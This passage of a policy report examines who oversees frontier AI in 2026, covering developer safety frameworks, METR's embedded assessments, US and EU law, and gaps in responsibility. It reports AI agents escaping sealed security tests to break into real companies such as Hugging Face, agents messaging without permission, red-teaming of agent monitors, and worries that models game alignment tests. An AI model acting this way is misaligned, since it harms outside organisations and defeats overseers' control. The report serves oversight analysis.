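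The main federal check in the United States is voluntary. In September, developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies are due to choose their auditors a month before there is a common standard to audit against. The implant maker PIP also chose its own certifier, though that certifier had a standard to apply.

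| Check | Who defines the danger | Who produces the evidence | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | The law in outline, the developer in detail | The developer | The developer |
| Illinois law | The law in outline, the developer in detail | The developer, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The developer |
| EU AI Act | EU rules in outline, the developer in detail | The developer, plus any tests the Commission runs | The developer or the Commission |
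| White House accord | Minimum standards due in January 2027 | The developer and the auditor it hires | The developer |

### A legal duty met by the developer's own document

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to both California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers severe harm, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI decides how to tell whether a model is getting close to causing such harm.

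OpenAI sorts its models into tiers of ability. In biology and chemistry, a Tier 2 model can give a novice meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools available in 2021 could. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological weapon without a human. OpenAI tests which tier a model has reached and makes a "holistic judgment" of the results. It also decides how much risk is acceptable after its safeguards are in place. If the risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough protection.

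Outside experts "may" contribute, but OpenAI does not promise to consult any. Its legal department oversees changes to the framework, and the company itself assesses each year whether the framework is still adequate. Committees and boards within the OpenAI group review important changes, and the company publishes its reasons within 30 days.

Some parts of OpenAI's framework are still provisional. OpenAI has no settled tiers for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Most of its tiers for loss of control are also "exploratory". A regulator that used this framework to define those dangers would be relying on unfinished definitions.

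There is a good case for letting developers write such documents. OpenAI knows its models better than a state legislature does and can revise a tier faster than lawmakers can amend a statute. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, which is stricter than waiting for proof. Publication also helps outsiders find weaknesses. For example, they can see that the framework covers models used only inside OpenAI in just some cases, and then only for the risk that the models evade human oversight.

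*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI likewise keeps a second document, its Preparedness Framework, which can go beyond what the law requires. If a company puts its more demanding promises in the voluntary document, regulators have less to enforce. This matters especially for internal use, because the break-ins that interest the European Commission happened during testing.

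### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can examine the judgements that these documents leave to the developer, provided the developer gives them access. In October, Anthropic began giving six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to its own employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

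OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if the finding concerned a model about to be released.

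When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own, with ten working days of access. Anthropic did not pay for the evaluation, but it could edit METR's summary before METR gave it final approval. These terms are better than earlier ones.

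METR published two further reviews of Anthropic that autumn, on different terms:

| Subject and month of publication | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report alone | Could veto or redact it, but removed nothing |
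| AI-accelerated research, November | Extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

An assessor who is given access still depends on the developer's own tools. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found no other cases as serious.

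Six people who each read 200 transcripts a day would need about 30 years to read 9.2 million, so assessors have little choice but to use an AI model. In this search, Anthropic used its own model to look for misconduct by related models. But outside checks can make a developer more thorough. Preparing to show its records to someone else led Anthropic to find the transcripts it had missed.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

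Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the company's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. On misalignment, the company argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that existing protections would probably limit the harm from known problems. The report also includes Claude's review of this assessment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is about the 186-page report, notes that the company raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

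METR published its review of that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

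Doubt about an assessment's methods matters more than agreement with its result. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that an assessment method correctly clears 95% of safe models. If the method also clears 10% of dangerous models, a finding of "low risk" cuts the chance of danger from 10% to about 1%. If it clears 80% of dangerous models, the same finding cuts the chance only to about 9%. A reassuring report from a method that misses most dangerous models is therefore very weak evidence of safety, even when the report is right.

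METR's reason for agreeing will also stop applying as the models improve. In November, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

On the same day, METR criticised Anthropic's August report for understating this acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since its previous report. Five days after METR's criticism, the company announced that it had met its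 policy's threshold, though the timing does not prove that METR influenced the decision.

Readers outside Anthropic can't fully check METR's reasoning, so they have to trust its judgement of evidence that Anthropic provided. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its publication could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable worry if faster progress is dangerous. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

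### The dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor also needs employees who can explain what the evidence means and where else to look. On October 9, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

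Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company needs to protect secrets such as the details of its security, and it can discipline staff for a real breach without wanting to hide a danger. But whichever account is right, other employees may become more guarded with assessors, because they could lose their jobs if they misjudge what they may say. OpenAI could reduce that problem by agreeing in writing with each assessor which subjects staff may discuss. Its agreement with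 METR a month later suggests that the dispute did not end their cooperation.

### How this compares with drugs and devices

METR's September evaluation of Mythos 5.1 was more like reading a drug trial's summary tables than reanalyzing the trial, as the FDA does. METR's staff inside Anthropic may now see more than an FDA reviewer does, because FDA reviewers do not work in drug companies' offices. However, METR is a private nonprofit. The state officials who enforce the laws on Anthropic lack METR's access and may have to judge the company from its own documents and METR's redacted reports.

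The power to block a product also matters when a reviewer runs out of time. A drug stays off the market until the FDA finishes its review, but a developer can release a model before an American assessor has finished evaluating it. Even the European Commission has to intervene to restrict a model. The rush of approvals before FDA deadlines suggests that the power to refuse can weaken under pressure, but METR doesn't have that power at all.

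Frontier AI is also much less mature than most drugs and devices. A heart drug's maker can count deaths and strokes, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on that test. Cotra thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She wants the evidence to be open so that researchers can develop standards.

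Developers also release new models faster than outside evaluators publish their reviews. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's July models on November 5. By then it had evaluated a later release, Mythos 5.1, and, according to its list of publications, Opus 5.5. Rogers's finding that newer types of medical device fared worse under lighter rules is uncertain, but it suggests that an immature technology needs more outside testing than an established one.

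AI developers have less protection from liability than makers of fully approved devices, because they have no federal approval to invoke as a defence. A developer could still show a jury a favourable outside review as evidence of reasonable care. The legal-protection effect should therefore be weaker for AI, but the reliance effect remains possible.

### Whether the overseers are becoming more independent

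On this comparison, American officials defer to AI developers more than the FDA defers to drug and device makers. They accept the developer's definition of a dangerous ability as well as its evidence, and they can't delay a model's release while they look for more evidence. The Commission's powers are closer to the FDA's.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't make up for this. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to decline an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and says that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. This is an important difference from a bank examiner, whom the bank can't dismiss.

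The criticism dates from September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded team's reports. Since then, METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about both methods and results, which also counts against the idea that it merely approves what it sees. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, although METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

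METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In separate three-week exercises, METR staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found new vulnerabilities in both. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which gives it money to hire more people. Outside access also carries risk. Earlier in the year, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

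Britain's AI Security Institute is independent in another way because it is part of a government. It tested Claude Mythos 5 and itself reported an incident of unsanctioned behaviour, so the public did not have to wait for Anthropic to disclose it.

These changes have improved access and candour, but the developer still decides whether to release a model. METR's criticism can embarrass Anthropic, which may change its plans to avoid that. A company less concerned about its reputation could publish the criticism and release the model anyway.

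### Whether developers are getting used to danger

Developers could also become less careful without relying on anyone else to catch the danger. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are vulnerable to a drift that the sociologist Diane Vaughan described after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe. This could happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking the crew's lives.

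Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of such drift:

- **Production pressure:** a schedule or a competitor makes caution costly.
- **Past success:** people treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety.
- **Structural secrecy:** the division of work keeps warnings from those who could act on them.
- **Weakening oversight:** regulators and the firms they watch become partners.

Barkett and colleagues' main example of an overseer relying on the company it oversees is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. Barkett and colleagues see the same arrangement in AI, where companies write, conduct and enforce their own safety tests. The comparison also suggests that the power to block AI models may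 not be enough, since the FAA had the power to refuse the aircraft but certified it.

As evidence that the problem is widespread, they cite a review of 33 studies that found similar drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. For AI, they point to safety researchers who left their companies and to changes in safety policies. They admit they have no "smoking gun", and that the same facts would fit organisations learning under difficult conditions. They chose their historical cases because investigators had documented those failures well. Such cases can show how drift leads to disaster, but not how often organisations under the same pressures avoid one.

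Events at Anthropic in 2026 give mixed evidence of the drift that Vaughan described. In August the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse, according to ai.rud.is. That was a failure of oversight but not drift, because the company had not noticed the gap and so had not learned to accept it. Its first explanation of the break-ins looks more like drift. Mowshowitz recounts Calvin's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. That explanation treated a warning about the model as a fault in the test. But Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and in September it recognised the warning and judged the behaviour misaligned.

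Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell drift from learning. Researchers would collect every published version of the companies' safety policies, record whether each change made them stricter or looser, and compare the dates with those of new safety findings and competitors' releases. Drift should show up as rules loosening after competitors' releases, and learning as changes that follow new safety findings. Anthropic's decision to drop its unconditional promise to pause would be hard to classify, because the company cited both inconclusive tests and careless rivals. Researchers would need many revisions from several companies to see a pattern.

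## AI dangers that each party may expect another to catch

When a company grows used to a danger in its own work, it is clear who is responsible. When a danger arises between organisations, or from all developers together, each party can more easily assume that someone else will act. This could happen with security tests, biological weapons, products built on another firm's model and the pace of the industry. If a danger is missed in any of these cases, the reason may instead be that somebody already had the job of catching it and did it badly.

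### Security tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a new model, developers test how well it can break into computers. They switch off some of its safeguards to see its full abilities, and they usually try to seal the test off from the internet. In 2026 several of these tests reached real organisations.

OpenAI's case is the simplest because the company set up and supervised the test itself. In July its models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and announced it on July 16. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was responsible but not which model was behind it. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own.

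People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The sequence below comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents going online and exchanging messages without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages |
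| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| July 5 | Agents had caused an internal service to fail | The security team fixed known weaknesses, and testing resumed |
| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and made the link to Hugging Face a day later |

The agents broke into Hugging Face around July 11, six days after the security team began dealing with the outage. OpenAI ran the test, had the warnings and could have stopped it at any time. It had a duty to keep its experiment out of other people's computers, whatever AI law says about research. OpenAI was responsible for the danger and mishandled it, so this was not a responsibility gap.

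Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that in many older disasters people knew about the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. Part of OpenAI's difficulty seems to have been that different teams each knew something and nobody combined what they knew.

In Anthropic's incidents, an outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests, and Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access. Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither firm realised this until OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records on July 23.

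By the next day Anthropic had found the first three break-ins, which dated back as far as April. It notified the victims on July 27 and told the public on July 30. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic disclosed the fourth break-in on September 9, about eight months after it happened in January.

This is closer to the Duke transplant. Either firm could have checked the connection before the tests or watched the logs during them, and each seems to have taken the seal for granted. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that its earlier security work had missed "third-party evaluations above all". By the end of August it had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do three things:

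- confirm before each test that the environment is sealed
- tell the model what is off limits
- run a live monitor that alerts a person and ends the test if the model breaks those limits

Partners therefore have a written duty that nobody clearly had before. The rival explanation is still somewhat plausible, because Anthropic chose its partner and could have withheld the model until it saw proof of the seal. Anthropic partly accepts this, writing that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

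Outside checks can also create danger. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in one of its tests. The institute ran its fictional scenario 122 times with models from Anthropic and OpenAI and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs, according to a Reuters report on Euronext. Some agents directed potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations. As more outsiders test models without the usual safeguards, tests can go wrong in more places.

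Meta reported a similar incident, according to Axios, and Google later confirmed one, according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). The victims of such tests depend heavily on the developer's honesty because some never notice the intrusion. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's view that the law should require prompt written notice to any organisation whose security a model gets past during development or testing.

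### Whether EU law reaches research

Lawyers dispute whether the European Commission's powers extend to a model that a company is only testing. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service, but there is an exception: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion" (text from the legal archive ETO AGORA).

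On one reading, the break-ins fall outside the Act because they happened during tests before release. On another, a test that reaches real companies becomes a test in real-world conditions. The second reading is difficult because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to leave. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. Avoiding such a gap is a good reason for the law to cover escapes, but it does not settle whether the current text covers them.

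The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, treats it as an open question whether the Act applies to AI used only inside the company that developed it. The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service, and companies outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. But it exempts models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. A model that also drafts contracts for the company's lawyers might lose that exemption, while the exemption would more plausibly cover a model used only in experiments.

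The Commission's best argument may be that developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks during development as well as after release. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is weaker for the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

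*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies, and Stanciuc reported that the start of formal proceedings could be delayed until January. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU. Another incident, in which OpenAI's models had targeted a German website, came to light in early September.

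Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, it may lack the power to stop a dangerous test. The Act lets it ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer for refusing. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, may therefore have understated these powers when he told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and can only impose fines. But withdrawing models from the market would not stop tests of unreleased ones, for which a fine after the event may be the only real threat. Until the Commission or a court settles the scope of the exemption, no regulator has a clear duty to oversee these tests in the EU, and the information about them stays mostly with the developers.

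### Biological weapons and the companies that make DNA

Someone who gets dangerous advice from an AI model still needs materials. For some biological weapons, that could mean ordering DNA from a gene-synthesis company. These companies can screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Lehane calls screening "an important physical safeguard against AI-enabled biological threats".

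Screening of synthetic DNA orders has been largely voluntary in the United States. Under a 2024 federal framework, researchers with federal grants were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan again proposed making screening a condition of federal research money, and proposed enforcing the condition instead of relying on voluntary assurances. Because both versions work through research funding, neither covers buyers without a grant.

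California's AB 1864 would require gene-synthesis companies, and makers of benchtop machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA, to follow federal screening standards. By September 9 the bill had passed the legislature and was on its way to Governor Gavin Newsom. If it became law, suppliers under California's jurisdiction would have to screen no matter who the customer is. But its strength would depend on those standards, which the federal government can weaken or leave unfinished.

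Partial screening protects less than it seems to. Suppose that suppliers who screen handle 90% of all orders and catch 90% of the dangerous orders they receive. If attackers' orders were spread across suppliers in the same way as other orders, screening would stop 81% of them. But an attacker who looks for a supplier that doesn't screen can avoid screening entirely. A developer that counted on screening to stop 81% of dangerous orders would overestimate its protection most against the most careful attackers.

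Each party also sees only part of an attack. The developer has only the conversation to go on when deciding whether to refuse, and the supplier has only the DNA order. Screening is least dependable for the new kinds of weapon that Anthropic's policy describes, because a new design may not resemble anything on a screening list. The developer may know more than any supplier about what its models can design, and would have to share that knowledge for screening to keep up.

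Responsibility for some failures in this area is clear. When Anthropic's classifiers for biological misuse had an eleven-month gap, the company failed at a job it had given itself. But a developer is responsible only for its own models. An attacker may get past those models' safeguards, or download a model that has none, and then order from a supplier that has no duty to check orders. This responsibility gap is unusually easy to close, because the supplier already has the information and power to act and lacks only the duty.

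There is little sign that developers take less care because they trust the screeners. OpenAI endorsed AB 1864, which suggests that it thinks screening is too weak to rely on. This is only modest evidence, however, because the bill's costs fall on other companies.

### Products built on another company's model

Many companies that sell AI products rent or download the underlying model from someone else, and the danger can come from the combination of model and product. A model might answer medical questions cautiously in its developer's tests but recklessly in an app that instructs it to be agreeable and never send customers elsewhere.

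The developer can't test every combination. If 10,000 companies build on a model and the developer updates it six times a year, that makes 60,000 combinations a year. At one week of work each, testing them all would take more than 1,100 people working full time.

Standard contracts generally make the customer, in this case the product maker, responsible for checking that a model's output suits the intended use. But the product maker often can't see how the developer trained the model or what an update changed. Unlike the downstream firm in Laufer and colleagues' model, it may not learn how much safety work the developer has left undone until something goes wrong.

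Under EU law, the developer of a general-purpose model normally has to give product makers documentation about the model's abilities and limits. A company that builds a product on the model becomes the provider of an AI system, with duties that depend on what the system is for. The European Commission says both sets of rules apply to AI agents.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) describes two further rules that extend responsibility from one company to the next. Under the first, organisations that use high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee them. The second, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, treats AI systems as products and widens the range of companies that injured people can hold liable. It applies to products sold from December 9, 2026.

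Singhal thinks this approach is right but that it stops too early, because the people who selected the training data and wrote the model's guiding principles also shaped what it does. A flaw they introduce reaches every product built on the model at once, so a second product running on the same model is a poor check on the first. This is a good reason for the developer to keep duties of its own even if every product maker tests well.

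Duties are least clear when someone changes the model. A company that retrains a model heavily can become its provider under the AI Act, and the Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that, so a company could sell a product with a much more dangerous version of a model and still fall below the threshold. The company would have duties for the product, but it would be unclear who, if anyone, had the Act's duties for the altered model.

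Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer can't change the downloaded copies. A product maker can therefore test exactly the version it sells without worrying about an unannounced update. But if somebody later discovers a serious flaw, the developer can't recall the copies and may not know who has them. The Act also exempts many free and open-source models from the documentation duty, though not those classified as posing systemic risk.

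A company that makes both the model and the product has much less room to blame others. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policy.

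OpenAI may defeat these allegations, but it can't argue that another company should have tested ChatGPT. If a start-up had sold the same chatbot using another developer's model, the states would also have had to work out whether the harm came from the model, the start-up's instructions or both. The start-up might also have been unable to pay damages.

The product maker is therefore responsible for much of the danger from combined products, and a maker that never tests its product has neglected its job. The gaps arise when the maker can't do that job because a rented model changes without notice, a flaw in a downloaded model is discovered after sale, or the danger lies in training choices that only the developer can examine.

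### Risk from the industry as a whole

Every developer could keep its own risk within a limit while the industry as a whole exceeded it. Suppose six developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and each considers anything under 5% acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 11%. Each company has stayed within its limit, and none is responsible for calculating the combined risk.

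AI that speeds up AI research also shortens the time everyone else has to prepare. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and competitors have reason to keep up. Suppose that hospitals and laboratories need 24 months to prepare for some dangerous AI ability, and that the industry will reach it in 20. If one developer slows down alone, the ability arrives only a month later, because its rivals are close behind. If all of them slow down, it arrives a year later. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that slowing down alone would not give society enough time, even though a joint slowdown would.

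Existing duties apply to each company separately. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Pistillo notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A developer could assess its risks thoroughly under both and still add to a race that leaves everyone less prepared.

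Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry don't bind anyone else. Lehane calls for common measures of how far AI is improving itself and shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but acknowledges that frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules. Competitors would also risk breaking competition law if they privately agreed to slow down.

Governments can pass laws that bind every developer within their borders, and protecting the public is part of their purpose. But that general purpose doesn't give any official the job of measuring the industry's combined risk or limiting its pace. So although one could argue that governments are already responsible for this danger and are neglecting it, no official is failing at an assigned task.

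The European Commission comes closest to having the information, because it has sent requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world. But the Act gives it powers over particular companies and their models, not over how fast the industry moves. This is the clearest responsibility gap among the dangers considered here. Enforcing the current rules better would not close it, because nobody is breaking them.

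### Which dangers are real gaps

Several of these dangers have one part with a clear owner and another with none, so the table lists the parts separately.

| Danger | Who has the duty | Who has the information | Who has the power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own test reaches outside systems | The developer | The developer, if its teams share what they see | The developer | Weakly enforced duty |
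| A test built by a partner reaches outside systems | Unclear at Anthropic until August 2026 | Either firm, by checking | Either firm | Gap, which Anthropic's new requirements narrow |
| No regulator oversees tests before release | Disputed in the EU | Mostly the developer | The Commission, perhaps through fines | Real gap until the law is settled |
| A model helps with a biological weapon | The developer | The developer, while it hosts the model | The developer, while it hosts the model | Weakly enforced duty for hosted models |
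| A supplier fills a dangerous DNA order | Nobody, unless a law requires screening | The supplier, for known dangers | The supplier | Real gap wherever screening is voluntary |
| A product maker sells an untested combination | The product maker | The product maker, by testing | The product maker | Weakly enforced duty |
| A rented model changes without notice | The product maker | The developer | Both firms | Real gap unless a contract requires notice |
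| A flaw in an open-weight model appears after sale | The product maker, for its own product | Whoever finds the flaw | Each product maker, for its own copy | Real gap unless someone must warn the others |
| The industry's combined risk grows too high | Nobody | Nobody has the whole picture | Governments, if they pass new laws | Real gap |

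## Rules that settle who answers for the remaining risk

Residual risk is any danger that remains after a product has passed every required check. Several of the gaps in AI safety exist because no rule settles who must keep looking for dangers after those checks, or who pays if harm occurs.

### Two drug labels

In April 2000 a clinic in Vermont injected Diana Levine, a professional musician, with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug entered an artery, gangrene set in and surgeons amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not tell doctors to avoid the clinic's method of injection. A jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, and Wyeth argued that federal approval of the label blocked her claim.

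In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that FDA approval of a drug's label did not protect Wyeth from a Vermont jury's finding that the warning was inadequate. FDA regulations let a brand-name manufacturer strengthen a warning first and get approval afterwards, so Wyeth could have satisfied both the agency and the jury. The court held that a manufacturer bears responsibility for its label "at all times". It noted that the FDA had about 11,000 drugs to monitor and that manufacturers know more about their own drugs than the agency does. A manufacturer can still defeat a claim of inadequate warning with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

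Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the court reached the opposite result for generic drugs. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took generic metoclopramide for digestive problems and developed a severe movement disorder. They said the label should have warned more strongly about long-term use. But a generic drug must carry the same label as the brand-name original, and its manufacturer can't change the wording on its own. The court held, five to four, that this blocked the claims. The majority accepted that the difference from *Wyeth* "makes little sense" from the women's point of view, since they could have sued if their pharmacists had supplied the brand-name drug.

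The rule works tolerably well while the original manufacturer still sells the drug and updates the label. Justice Sotomayor's dissent cited studies suggesting that between a third and a half of generic drugs no longer had a brand-name version on the market. The remaining manufacturers of such a drug receive injury reports but can't change the label on their own. The FDA has been able to order label changes since 2007, but it has thousands of other labels to watch. A label can therefore have no one actively keeping it up to date, even though several parties could ask for a change.

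In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic manufacturers strengthen their own warnings, which would also have exposed them to lawsuits. It withdrew the proposal in 2018. In 2020 Congress gave the agency a clearer way to update some old generic labels after the original approval has lapsed. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), California's Supreme Court let two children sue a drug's former manufacturer over a generic label, although the company had sold its rights to the drug years earlier. Most other states' courts have refused to make one company pay for injuries from another's product.

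### The nuclear operator's duty

Nuclear law makes one party responsible for safety throughout the life of a plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) give "prime responsibility for safety" to the organisation that runs the facility. An American operator may hire contractors for quality control but remains responsible for the result, and passing an inspection does not transfer that responsibility to the inspector. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every operating plant and can fine the operator or shut the plant down.

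The operator must also arrange in advance to pay for an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each plant carries its own insurance, and if that runs out, every reactor operator in the country contributes to a shared pool. This gives operators a financial reason to care how well other plants are run. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurance pools paid roughly $71 million, according to PPC Land (2026). Each plant's insurance and the shared pool now total about $16 billion. The act caps the industry's liability at that amount, so victims of a larger disaster would depend on Congress for further compensation.

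A clear duty still needs enforcing. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency then agreed to let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so largely to spare the company expense. The operator eventually paid more than $33 million in penalties, partly because employees had misled the regulator. The operator had the duty and neglected it, so there was no responsibility gap and it was easy to decide whom to punish.

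### The Illinois bill that would have protected developers

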